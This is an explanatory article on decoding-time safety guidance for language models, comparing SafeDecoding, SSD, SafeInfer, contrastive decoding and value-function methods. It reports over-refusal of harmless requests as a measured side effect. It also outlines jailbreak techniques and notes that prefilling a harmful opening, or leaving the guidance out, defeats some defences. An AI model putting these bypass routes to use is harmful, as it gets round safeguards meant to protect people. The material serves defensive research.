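# Decoding-Time Safety Guidance for Language Models and How Easily It Can Be Removed

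## How a language model writes, and where a safety layer can act

Decoding-time safety guidance is a family of methods for making a language model's answers safer while the model is writing them. A language model writes by repeatedly computing which short piece of text is likely to come next. Guidance alters the result of each computation to make refusals and harmless continuations more likely and dangerous ones less likely. It doesn't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, so it is easy to add to an existing model, but whoever runs the model can also leave it out.

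### The decoding loop

Software cuts text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, from about a dozen to more than a hundred in current models. Each layer updates the list using the lists of earlier tokens. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. All these calculations use the model's weights, which stay fixed while the model writes.

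From the last token's activation at the top of the stack, the model computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and τ is the temperature, which the person running the model chooses. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives a toy example in which the text so far is "The dog chased" and the vocabulary has only three candidates. The table gives the candidates' scores and their probabilities at three temperatures. The last column shows the effect of subtracting 2 from the score of "cat" before the softmax.

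| Candidate | Score | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 2 | "cat" lowered by 2, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2.0 | 0.659 | 0.864 | 0.502 | 0.207 |
| ball | 1.0 | 0.242 | 0.117 | 0.304 | 0.564 |
| car | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.019 | 0.194 | 0.229 |

The program then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, so at τ = 1 "car" still comes up about one time in ten. The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. This whole loop is called decoding. Because each chosen token becomes part of the input for every later step, one early choice can determine the direction of an entire answer.

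The last column of the table shows a small example of guidance. The model's weights and the scores it computes are unchanged, but "ball" is now the most likely continuation.

### Where guidance can act

Guidance can change the model's activations by adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that makes some behaviour, such as refusing, more or less likely. It can also change the next-token probabilities directly, usually with the help of a second model that makes its own prediction for the same position. SafeDecoding, a method from 2024, mixes in the predictions of a copy of the original model fine-tuned to refuse.

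The remaining option is to score the unfinished answer. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, define the value function for this purpose:

V(x, y₁…yₜ) = P(the finished answer is safe | x, y₁…yₜ)

where x is the request, y₁…yₜ are the tokens written so far, and the model continues from there on its own. A program can use an estimate of V to favour the next tokens that keep it high. The change still lands on the next-token probabilities, but the signal comes from where the answer is heading. The boundaries are loose, and Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, sort the field differently, setting apart methods that search and backtrack among possible continuations and methods that prompt the model to check itself.

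Training changes the weights, so every copy of the model carries its effect. It costs more, and developers have to repeat it for each new model. Filters use a classifier to inspect the request or the answer and block it if the risk looks too high. As Einbinder and colleagues point out, the classifier does not determine what the model should write instead. Guidance does determine this. Its advocates often describe it as training-free, but that is true only of the model being guided. Somebody usually still has to train the second model or the estimator of V.

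Between 2019 and 2021, before today's chat models, researchers used this idea to control toxicity, since the models of that time had no refusal training and could continue an innocent opening with abuse. Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM, 2019) used a small classifier to adjust GPT-2's activations at each step. GeDi (2020) reweighted next-token probabilities with a smaller model that could write in either a wanted or an unwanted style. DExperts (2021) used two small models, an expert trained on inoffensive text and an anti-expert trained on toxic text, and added the difference between their scores to the large model's scores. The models and the focus on toxicity are dated, but current methods still use the same designs.

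### Refusal training and jailbreaks

Most chat models already have a safeguard in their weights before anyone adds guidance. The developer starts from a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and fine-tunes it, that is, trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Some of these pair a harmful request x with a refusal y₁…yₙ, and training lowers the quantity

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

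which amounts to making each token of the refusal more probable, given the request and the tokens before it. A small dose goes a long way. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the examples and the model then responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

At OpenAI, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, found that when a model must either comply or refuse, its choice depends too much on how innocent the request sounds. An earlier model refused a question in one wording and answered it fully in another. When training GPT-5, they calculated the reward by multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a clearly unsafe answer received no reward however helpful it was. The model was still meant to refuse when it could not safely answer even part of a request.

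The choice of training method also affects what happens inside the model. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three methods on three open models. The comparison covered whether refusal avoids depending on a few fragile components, whether safety leaves general ability intact, and whether small edits can correct the model's behaviour. No method met all three criteria.

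A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer requests its developers trained it to refuse. Known methods include translating the request into a language with little training data, framing it as fiction, persuading the model, and using strings of characters found by automated search. An attacker only needs to be able to send the model text.

### Why the first few tokens matter

Refusal training mostly changes the opening of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested this on 330 harmful instructions in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. The chat version of Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which has no refusal training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the researchers started each of its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%.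 With Google's Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model has already learned from ordinary writing that a text opening with an apology seldom goes on to comply, so training can produce refusals just by teaching the model to open with an apology.

Qi and colleagues also compared the token-by-token predictions of base and chat models along harmful answers. The predictions differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less afterwards, so little stops a chat model from continuing a harmful answer once it has started. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama chat model went on to produce harmful text in 42.1% of cases. Further fine-tuning on 256 examples in which an answer starts badly and then turns into a refusal cut that to 2.8%. The weakness therefore comes from the usual training data, and developers can reduce it.

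Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the pattern in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Once a refusal is under way, the base model already predicts the rest of it well, so training on the later tokens changes the model little. They prove that if the model gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at that position, which governs how far training can move them, is smaller than C√(2ε) for some constant C. This bound is close to zero when the model is nearly certain. In their measurements on two Llama models, though, the probability of later tokens settled around 0.5, where the bound is too loose to show that the gradient is small. The measurements therefore support the general direction of the argument more than its strict form, which requires near certainty.

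Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, can also settle early on whether to refuse. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) examined four open reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. A simple classifier that saw only the activation at the first token of the thinking predicted whether the model would refuse with a balanced accuracy of up to about 88%, where chance is 50%. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the thinking. *ShallowDefend* (2026) treats early concentration as the known state of current models, but describes a training design in which the model assesses the request first. With that design, the effect of training spreads over the assessment and peaks near the decision.

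The early tokens are a convenient place to apply guidance. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) observed in *SafeDecoding* that even when a jailbreak succeeds, words that would begin a refusal remain among the most probable candidates. A modest increase in their probability at the start can make them the top choice, and the model then continues the refusal without further guidance. Guiding only the early tokens also saves computation and affects harmless answers less. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) also uses these opening words.

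This approach depends on the model detecting harm. *First Token Matters* (2026) describes a method that inserts a learned signal when a reasoning model begins its reasoning. The method improved safety in general but helped less against some stronger attacks, possibly because those attacks interfere with the detection of harm. Guidance that ends after a few tokens also does nothing to stop an answer from becoming harmful later.

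### Attack success and over-refusal

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Some papers report its complement, the defence success rate. Both depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets and on who judges the answers.

A single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing. If each independent attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. When p is 1%, that chance is about 60% over 90 attempts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2 7B 50 harmful requests a hundred times each, in their original wording and at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. Their stricter judge, a language model, counted half of the requests as successful attacks.

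The choice of judge can matter even more. In the same study, attacks through rarely used languages scored 96.0% when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% under the stricter judge. In 31 of 50 answers the researchers reviewed by hand, the model had merely translated the request back into English. The study had no independent human labels to check the judges against, so either could be inaccurate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) concludes that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable things and the judge measures those things accurately. Before-and-after figures from one experiment are therefore more reliable than a ranking of methods across papers.

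Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. Researchers measure it with harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as those in the XSTest test set. A low attack success rate means little without a measure of over-refusal, because a model that refused everything would score zero. In an experiment in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), two kinds of safety training raised over-refusal in a small reasoning model from 1.6% to 41.2% with one and 36.4% with the other. The decoding-time methods that Ri and colleagues tried on reasoning models either changed little or reduced attack success while increasing over-refusal.

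The opening phrase may again be part of the problem. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits the refusals used in training into the statement ("I can't help") and the reason for it, and finds that the statement drives false refusals. Training on the reasons alone reduced false refusals and rarely made the model less safe. If so, methods that push a model towards a stock apology reinforce the kind of statement that makes it refuse too much.

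### Who runs the loop

How useful guidance is depends on who controls the decoding loop, and there are three parties to consider. The first is a user who can only send text, which is the usual position of someone using a hosted model, available only through its provider's servers. This user can try jailbreaks but cannot directly change the activations, the probabilities or the program that adjusts them.

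The operator is whoever runs the generation loop and wants the safety layer. This may be the provider of a hosted model, or a school or company that has downloaded an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can obtain) and serves it to its own users.

The third party is someone who holds the weights and does not want the safety layer. They have the same files as the operator of an open model and run the decoding loop themselves, so they can leave out the guidance without needing a jailbreak. Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that attackers readily control the decoding of open models.

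Open models also help operators who want to add a safety layer. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that methods that act during decoding often need access to a model's internals. For a hosted model, usually only the provider has that access, so an outside organisation that wants to add such a layer itself will generally need an open model.

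## Guidance from a second model trained to refuse

A safety expert is a copy of a language model with some extra training in refusing harmful requests. It predicts slightly different next tokens from the original, and the differences in probability show which tokens lead towards a refusal. A program can add these differences to the original model's probabilities while the original writes. SafeDecoding (Xu et al., 2024) works this way, and researchers have tested several newer methods against it.

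### Training the safety expert

Xu and colleagues began with 36 harmful questions in 18 categories, such as fraud, weapons and self-harm. They asked the original model each question twice and had GPT-4 check the answers. They kept only explicit refusals for the training set, so it held at most 72 examples. To keep the later tests fair, they avoided questions resembling those in AdvBench, one of their test sets. They fine-tuned with LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of additional ones. The fine-tuning took less than a minute per model.

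An expert trained on the original model's own refusals keeps much the same phrasing and mainly refuses more often. Public datasets of refusals already existed, but training on their wording would shift the expert's predictions, most of all for the opening tokens. The two models' predictions would then differ in phrasing as well as in safety, and combining them could produce a token that was ungrammatical or made no sense in context.

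The expert is a poor assistant on its own. On MT-Bench, which grades a model's answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10, Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023, scored 6.70 and its expert scored 3.46, because the expert tends to refuse harmless prompts too. The expert alone was also somewhat easier to jailbreak than the combination of both models. One attack succeeded 18% of the time against the expert and 4% against the combination.

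### How the two predictions combine

At each guided position, the program runs both models on the same text and takes the k most probable tokens from each. It keeps only the tokens that appear on both lists, and chooses the smallest k that leaves at least c of them:

V = Vₖ ∩ V′ₖ, with the smallest k for which |V| ≥ c

Xu and colleagues set c to 5, so a token must be reasonably probable under both models. The original's list supplies varied and relevant continuations, and the expert's list favours refusals when the request is harmful. If c is too small, the program has few tokens to choose from and the answers become less varied and helpful.

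For each token x on the shared list, the program then computes

P(x) = p(x) + α(p′(x) − p(x))

where p is the original model's probability, p′ the expert's, and α the guidance strength. Setting α to 0 gives the original model's prediction and setting it to 1 gives the expert's. Values in between give a weighted average. Xu and colleagues used α = 3, which goes well beyond the expert and exaggerates whatever the two models disagree about. (They allow only α ≥ 0; a later section deals with negative values.)

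Suppose a jailbreak has made "Sure" the most likely opening, with a probability of 0.60, while "I", which could begin "I cannot", has 0.10. The expert gives "Sure" 0.05 and "I" 0.80. At α = 3 the formula gives:

"Sure": 0.60 + 3 × (0.05 − 0.60) = −1.05

"I": 0.10 + 3 × (0.80 − 0.10) = 2.20

The table shows the same calculation at other strengths. The two tokens draw level at α = 0.4.

| α | "Sure" | "I" |
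|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| 1 (expert) | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 3 | −1.05 | 2.20 |

Neither −1.05 nor 2.20 can be a probability. For α above 1, the formula gives a token a negative value whenever p′/p is less than 1 − 1/α. At α = 3 that limit is two thirds, so the value is negative whenever the expert cuts the token's probability by more than a third. Negative values must therefore be common. Xu and colleagues write only that they normalise the values to add up to one, and they give no rule for negative ones in the main text or appendix. Dividing both values by their total, 1.15, would leave "Sure" at −0.91, so the program needs some further step.

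*Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) restates the formula and mentions softmax as one way to normalise. For these two tokens, softmax gives "I" about 0.96 and "Sure" about 0.04. Replacing negative values with zero instead would give 1 and 0. Softmax has a drawback here, because it turns a value of zero into exp(0) = 1 before dividing. If the shared list also held three tokens to which both models assign almost no probability, each would receive about 0.08 and "I" would drop to 0.73.

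The choice of rule didn't affect the main results, because Xu and colleagues used greedy decoding and "I" has the highest probability under either rule. The choice matters when the program draws tokens at random. They also tried top-p sampling, which draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Attack success rose slightly as p increased, since the program sometimes drew a harmful token that the guidance had made less likely.

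When a request is harmless, both models should give similar probabilities, so the difference is close to zero and even a strength of 3 changes little. This depends on the expert recognising harmless requests, which it often fails to do.

To save computation and limit over-refusal, SafeDecoding guides only the first two tokens, and the original model writes the rest. In tests on Vicuna, guiding more tokens or raising α above 3 brought little further improvement.

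### Results on Vicuna and Llama 2

The main tests used Vicuna-7B, which has weak refusal training, and the chat version of Llama-2 7B. These results are from 2024, and newer models have long since replaced both. The GCG attack automatically searches for a string of characters to add to the request. AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request, and DeepInception places the request inside layers of fiction. The attack rows in the table give attack success rates.

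| Measure | Vicuna, unguided | Vicuna, SafeDecoding | Llama 2, unguided | Llama 2, SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 4% | 32% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| PAIR | 88% | 4% | 18% | 4% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Jailbreak templates from the web | 40% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| MT-Bench score | 6.70 | 6.63 | 6.38 | 6.07 |
| Time per token | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

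Llama 2 already resisted most of these attacks, so the Vicuna columns are more informative. None of the six other defences that Xu and colleagues tried brought DeepInception's success rate on Vicuna below 88%. A filter that rejects improbable text stopped GCG completely but did nothing against the other attacks on Vicuna. Another defence had the model check its own answers for harm, and on Llama 2 it flagged so many harmless answers that the MT-Bench score fell to 1.31.

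In another experiment, the researchers used the expert as a classifier, asking it whether each request was harmful instead of mixing its predictions into the original model's. On Vicuna, DeepInception still succeeded 98% of the time and AutoDAN 70%. The Llama 2 expert often answered the request instead of classifying it. The expert's next-token predictions evidently contain information about harm that is missing from its answers when it is asked directly.

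*TrajGuard* (2026) groups SafeDecoding with later methods that score tokens or partial answers, and criticizes them all for treating safety as a yes-or-no classification and merely applying it to smaller pieces of text. This criticism is fairly accurate for methods that prune risky tokens. It is less accurate for SafeDecoding, because the expert also supplies the wording of a refusal and the explicit yes-or-no version of the same expert worked much worse.

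One expert can also serve several models. Xu and colleagues trained a shared Vicuna-based expert on refusals collected from different models. It protected Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco-7B, another open model, about as well as separate experts did. All three belong to Meta's Llama family, so the experiment doesn't show that an expert would transfer to an unrelated model.

### Refusal phrases and refusals that don't last

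Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of stock refusals, such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI". SafeDecoding works by making such phrases more likely. An answer containing "I'm sorry" therefore counts as a successful defence even if harmful content follows.

In 31 of 250 responses, about 12%, the model first refused and then produced harmful content. Xu and colleagues call these cases rare and list them as a limitation. The failures follow from the design, since the original model takes over at the third token with the jailbreak still in its context.

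The researchers also had GPT-4 rate the harm in each answer from 1 to 5. For Vicuna, the ratings mostly agree with the phrase count. Under GCG, for example, the average fell from 4.7 to 1.12. For Guanaco, the two measures sometimes disagree. DeepInception's success rate fell from 100% to 2%, but the average harm rating fell only from 4.34 to 2.54. Many of the answers counted as refusals by the phrase list must still have contained something harmful.

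Wang and colleagues later retested SafeDecoding using the language model Qwen-max as the judge. On Vicuna, SafeDecoding cut the attack success rate from 86% to 0% for GCG, from 80% to 4% for PAIR and from 58% to 0% for DeepInception. The large improvement on Vicuna is therefore real, even though the original counting method was weak.

The same retest found that SafeDecoding gave no protection when an attacker could fix the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer in advance. Llama-2 7B went on to give harmful answers in 34.2% of cases without guidance and 34.5% with it. The rate for Vicuna was 68.8% both times. SafeDecoding guides only two tokens, which is too few to steer the model away from a harmful answer that has already begun.

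SafeDecoding also makes models refuse more harmless requests, though the measured increase depends heavily on how refusals are counted. Using a model judge, Wang and colleagues found that Llama-2 7B wrongly refused 20.0% of XSTest prompts without guidance and 28.4% with it. When they counted refusal phrases instead, the figures were 26.8% and 65.6%. The gap suggests that many answers opened with an apology and then helped anyway. In *SAFEINFER*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues reported an even larger increase for the same model, from 17.8% to 80.3%.

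MT-Bench scores barely reflected this drawback or a loss of ability in mathematics. Wang and colleagues found that SafeDecoding lowered Vicuna's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 24.6% to 15.5%. Llama-2 7B's score fell by only 1.3 points.

### A small expert that guides the whole answer

SafeDecoding needs an expert as large as the model it guides. Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD) uses a much smaller expert and keeps guiding the large model until the answer ends. Wang and colleagues used TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, to guide models with 7 and 13 billion. They fine-tuned TinyLlama on the kind of examples introduced by Qi and colleagues, in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. The small model may come from a different family than the large one, but it must have the same vocabulary because SSD compares their probabilities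 token by token.

The small model also speeds up text generation through speculative sampling. It drafts three tokens, and the large model checks all three at once, which takes much less time than producing them one after another. The program keeps the drafted tokens before the first one that fails the check, samples a replacement for that one and discards the rest.

Using TinyLlama in SafeDecoding's formula without other changes didn't work. A high guidance strength ruined the large model's performance on mathematics, and a low one gave too little protection. TinyLlama is much less capable than the models it guides, so the difference between their predictions reflects ability as well as caution. The program therefore needs a way to detect when the difference is about safety.

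SSD uses the match ratio for this. After every seven tokens, the program calculates

β = (tokens drafted by the small model and accepted) / 7

The ratio was high on mathematics problems but clearly lower on harmful requests, especially early in the answer, because TinyLlama favored refusal while the large model complied.

While the ratio stays high, the program picks from the tokens that both models rank highly, with a guidance strength of 0.3 for Llama 2. If this shared list contains none of the large model's top tokens, the program uses the large model's own list, so that the weaker model can't block a good answer. When the ratio drops below a threshold, initially 0.6, the program combines the top ten tokens of each model and raises the strength to 0.8. It can then choose a refusal even if the large model ranks the refusal's first word low. The threshold falls gradually while the program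 stays in the same mode, because the two models' predictions agree more as the answer gets longer.

In the earlier example, "Sure" still leads "I" by 0.435 to 0.31 at a strength of 0.3, but raising the strength to 0.8 puts "I" ahead by 0.66 to 0.16. The program always starts at the weaker strength and checks the ratio only after seven tokens, so it can let a harmful opening through. It then relies on TinyLlama having been trained to turn such answers around.

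The attack with a fixed opening tests this. The table gives attack success rates when the attacker supplies the first ten tokens. The last column is for the large model itself, fine-tuned on the same kind of recovery examples.

| Model | Unguided | SafeDecoding | SSD | Large model fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 33.0% | 33.9% | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| Llama-2 13B | 25.2% | 25.2% | 3.3% | not tested |
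| Vicuna-7B | 68.2% | 64.6% | 10.9% | 20.6% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | not tested | 2.5% | 0.9% |

For Llama-3.1 8B, the expert was Llama-3.2 1B. The large model's GSM8K score fell from 81.8% to 75.2% with SSD and to 10.3% with direct fine-tuning. Such a steep fall suggests the fine-tuning recipe suited this model badly, so the comparison probably makes SSD look better than it should. With SSD, Llama-2 13B's score fell from 32.3% to 26.5%, a relative drop of about 18%, compared with about 8% for Llama-3.1 8B. Over-refusal barely changed. On XSTest, Llama-2 7B's false refusal rate, as measured by the model judge, was 20.8% with SSD and 20.0% without guidance.

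SSD also cut the time per token by 8% for Vicuna, 11% for Llama-2 7B and 29% for Llama-2 13B. The 13B model is larger, so there was more time to save.

SafeDecoding defends better than SSD against some attacks. On Vicuna, PAIR succeeded 18% of the time against SSD and 4% against SafeDecoding. The corresponding rates were 10% and 0% for GCG, and 8% and 0% for DeepInception. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because TinyLlama's conversational style differs too much from Vicuna's. They didn't test any model larger than 13 billion weights, so it is unknown whether such a small expert could guide a much larger model.

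A pair of small models may avoid part of this problem. *SecDecoding* (Wang, Liu and colleagues) compares a small base model with a safety-tuned copy of it and uses the difference between their predictions to steer the large model. The two small models have similar general ability, so the difference should mostly reflect the safety training. In its tests, SecDecoding brought attack success close to zero. DExperts used a similar arrangement against toxic text in 2021.

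### Pushing away from a harmful model

Banerjee and colleagues' method, SafeInfer, instead uses a copy of the original model fine-tuned to give harmful answers, and pushes the original away from the copy's predictions. Before using the copy, SafeInfer adds a steering vector to the original model's activations. The researchers compute this vector from example prompts that pair harmful questions with safe answers.

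The decoding step starts by combining the two predictions. Let p(x) be the probability of token x from the original model with its steering vector, and h(x) the probability from the harmful copy. The program takes the larger of the two for each token and divides by the total:

C(x) = max(p(x), h(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ max(p, h)

It then subtracts nearly all of this from the original prediction:

P(x) = p(x) − λC(x), with λ = 0.99

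Suppose there are only two candidates. The original model gives "Sure" 0.60 and "I" 0.40, and the harmful copy gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The larger values are 0.95 and 0.40, which add up to 1.35, so C is 0.704 for "Sure" and 0.296 for "I". After the subtraction, "Sure" has −0.097 and "I" has 0.107, so the refusal now ranks first.

Subtracting 99% of C changes little when the models agree. If both gave "Sure" 0.60 and "I" 0.40, C would be the same as p, and the results would be 0.006 and 0.004, in the same proportion as before. More generally, the probability of every token that the harmful copy doesn't favour is multiplied by the same factor, 1 − λ/Z, so the ranking among those tokens stays the same. Only tokens that the harmful copy makes more likely become less likely relative to the others.

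This may help explain why the side effects were small. With the full method, Llama-2 7B refused 20.1% of harmless prompts on XSTest, up from 17.8%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 46.9% to 46.5%. Mistral 7B showed no increase in over-refusal.

Banerjee and colleagues tested the parts of SafeInfer separately, and the results show that the decoding step accounts for most of the reduction in successful attacks. These are the attack success rates for harmful questions asked without a jailbreak.

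| Model and test set | Unguided | Steering vector only | Decoding step only | Full SafeInfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, AdvBench | 20.0% | 14.6% | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| Llama-2 7B, HEx-PHI | 49.1% | 23.6% | 5.5% | 3.6% |
| Llama-2 7B, TechHazardQA | 43.0% | 45.6% | 8.9% | 6.1% |
| Mistral 7B, AdvBench | 65.0% | 54.2% | 22.3% | 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B, HEx-PHI | 59.1% | 49.1% | 36.4% | 34.6% |

With guidance, Mistral still answered about a third of the HEx-PHI questions harmfully. In the same experiments, Llama 2 with SafeDecoding gave harmful answers to 4.9% of AdvBench questions and 6.4% of HEx-PHI questions, slightly worse than with SafeInfer. Banerjee and colleagues couldn't reproduce SafeDecoding for Mistral because they lacked details of its fine-tuning data.

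In the SafeInfer tests, unguided Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 49.1% of HEx-PHI questions. Xu and colleagues had measured 2% on the same test set by counting refusal phrases, and Wang, Zhu and Cheng found 0% with Qwen-max as the judge. The SafeInfer tests used a much broader standard, in which GPT-4 marked an answer as harmful if it raised any ethical concerns. Human reviewers agreed with more than 93% of GPT-4's judgements in a sample, but they may have applied the same broad standard. The drop from 49.1% to 3.6% is good evidence that SafeInfer changed the answers, but it doesn't show that Llama 2 was dangerous half of the time.

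Unlike SafeDecoding, SafeInfer requires its operator to create and store a model whose purpose is to answer harmful questions, and to make sure nobody else gets hold of it.

### Contrasting two prompts in one model

The second prediction can also come from the same model under a different instruction. The program runs the model twice for each token, once with a prompt that encourages safe answers and once with a prompt that encourages the opposite, and subtracts one set of predictions from the other. Researchers call this contrastive decoding. It needs no second set of weights but roughly doubles the computation per token.

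*TERM* (2026) still uses two early versions from 2024 as baselines. ROSE uses a reversed safety prompt to bring out undesirable predictions and then suppresses them. Self-CD targets over-refusal. It compares the model's predictions with and without an explicit emphasis on safety to reduce the model's overreaction to words that merely sound dangerous.

These methods use prompts written by hand. *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Adversarial Contrastive Decoding (ACD), which uses two trained soft prompts instead. Soft prompts are lists of numbers that take the place of words at the start of the model's input. Training adjusts these numbers and leaves the model's weights unchanged. One soft prompt is trained to make the model refuse harmful requests, and the other to make it comply. Both are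 also trained on ordinary answers to harmless requests, so that their effects differ mainly on harmful ones. Training uses 600 examples and takes a few minutes on a graphics processor.

During decoding, the program combines the scores that the model computes before the softmax:

z(x) = z_safe(x) − α · z_adversarial(x)

The softmax then turns the results into probabilities, so negative values cause no trouble here. In terms of probabilities, the formula makes each token's new probability proportional to

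p_safe(x) / p_adversarial(x)^α

Suppose that even with the safe prompt, "Sure" has a probability of 0.60 and "I" has 0.10. With the adversarial prompt, they have 0.95 and 0.01. At α = 0.5, "Sure" scores 0.60/√0.95 ≈ 0.62 and "I" scores 0.10/√0.01 = 1.00, so "I" now has the higher score.

The division can also give nonsense tokens high scores. A token with a probability of 0.001 under the safe prompt and 0.000001 under the adversarial one would get 0.001/√0.000001 = 1.00, the same as "I". SafeDecoding's shared list is designed to exclude such tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that safety rose and then fell as α increased, because a high α suppresses good candidates along with bad ones. They recommend an α of about 0.4 or 0.5.

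Across seven open models and five sets of harmful questions, ACD raised the average share of harmless answers from 71.4% with an ordinary safety prompt to 92.4%. Contrastive decoding with handwritten prompts reached 84.4%, so training the prompts accounts for only part of the improvement. The weakest models gained the most. BLOOM-7B, a multilingual model, went from 41.6% to 75.6%, while Vicuna-13B went from 92.2% to 97.2%.

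A strong adversarial prompt isn't enough on its own. When Zhang and colleagues subtracted its predictions from those of the model with no prompt, a Llama 2 model without refusal training gave harmless answers only 15 to 19% of the time. With the trained safe prompt in place, it did so 93 to 96% of the time. The subtraction increases a tendency to refuse that the safe prompt has already produced, but it can't create one. Zhang and colleagues give a similar explanation for SafeDecoding's lower scores on this model, which is that an expert made from a model that hardly ever refuses doesn't differ enough from the original.

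ACD preserved general ability in most tests, though Guanaco-7B lost some. Its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 92% of the time before ACD and 85% afterwards. The chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, which already had refusal training, had almost no room to improve on the main safety tests. They gave harmless answers to 98–100% of the questions without ACD and to 100% on all three test sets with it.

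## Guidance from a score of the unfinished answer

SafeDecoding and related methods steer a model by comparing two predictions of the next token. Other methods estimate the value function V, the chance that the answer will end safely if the model continues on its own.

### Training a classifier to estimate V

An exact V would require every possible continuation, and sampling even a few dozen continuations at each token would be far too slow. Einbinder and colleagues therefore train a small classifier that reads the model's activation at the latest token and returns an estimate, V̂. They had the model answer 5,000 prompts 16 or 24 times each, and a judge, Llama-3.1 8B, labelled every finished answer safe (r = 1) or unsafe (r = 0). Each position in an answer carries the label of its ending. Training of this kind normally lowers

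−[r log V̂ + (1 − r) log(1 − V̂)]

If 30 of 100 answers with the same opening end safely, this quantity is lowest on average when V̂ is 0.3. The classifier can therefore learn probabilities for unfinished answers from labels for whole ones.

Unsafe answers were rare, so the researchers gave them more weight (0.7 against 0.3) and added a factor that emphasises difficult examples. Both changes help the classifier learn from the few unsafe answers but distort its probabilities. The weights alone would turn a true 0.9 probability that an answer is safe into an estimate of 0.79. In tests, the classifier scored a safe answer above an unsafe one about 94 to 96% of the time, but its scores, read as probabilities, were off by 13 to 20 percentage points on average. On the BeaverTails dataset, with a cut-off of 0.5, its scores over the first quarter of the text identified only 53% of the answers that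 ended unsafe.

### Reweighting tokens by their value

A guided model should prefer tokens with a high V and otherwise stay close to the original. If p(y) is the original probability of token y and q(y) the new one, a single quantity can express both aims:

Σ q(y)V(y) − (1/λ) Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y))

The first sum is the average value of the next token. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q and p are identical and grows as they become more different. The guidance strength λ sets how much divergence to trade for more safety.

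To find the best q, consider moving a little probability onto token y. The total changes at the rate

V(y) − (1/λ)(log(q(y)/p(y)) + 1)

At the maximum, this rate must be the same for every token. Otherwise, moving probability from a token with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would improve the total. So log(q(y)/p(y)) must equal λV(y) plus a constant, which gives

q(y) = p(y) · exp(λV(y)) / Z

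where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Controlled Decoding, a method from 2023, uses this rule.

Suppose token A has a probability of 0.7 and a value of 0.2, while token B has a probability of 0.3 and a value of 0.9. At λ = 5:

A: 0.7 × exp(1.0) = 1.90

B: 0.3 × exp(4.5) = 27.01

Dividing by the total, 28.91, gives A a probability of 0.066 and B 0.934. The average value of the next token rises from 0.41 to 0.85. The combined quantity comes to 0.673, compared with 0.410 for the original probabilities and 0.659 for always choosing B. (With a negative λ, the same rule would favour A.)

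### Adding the score instead

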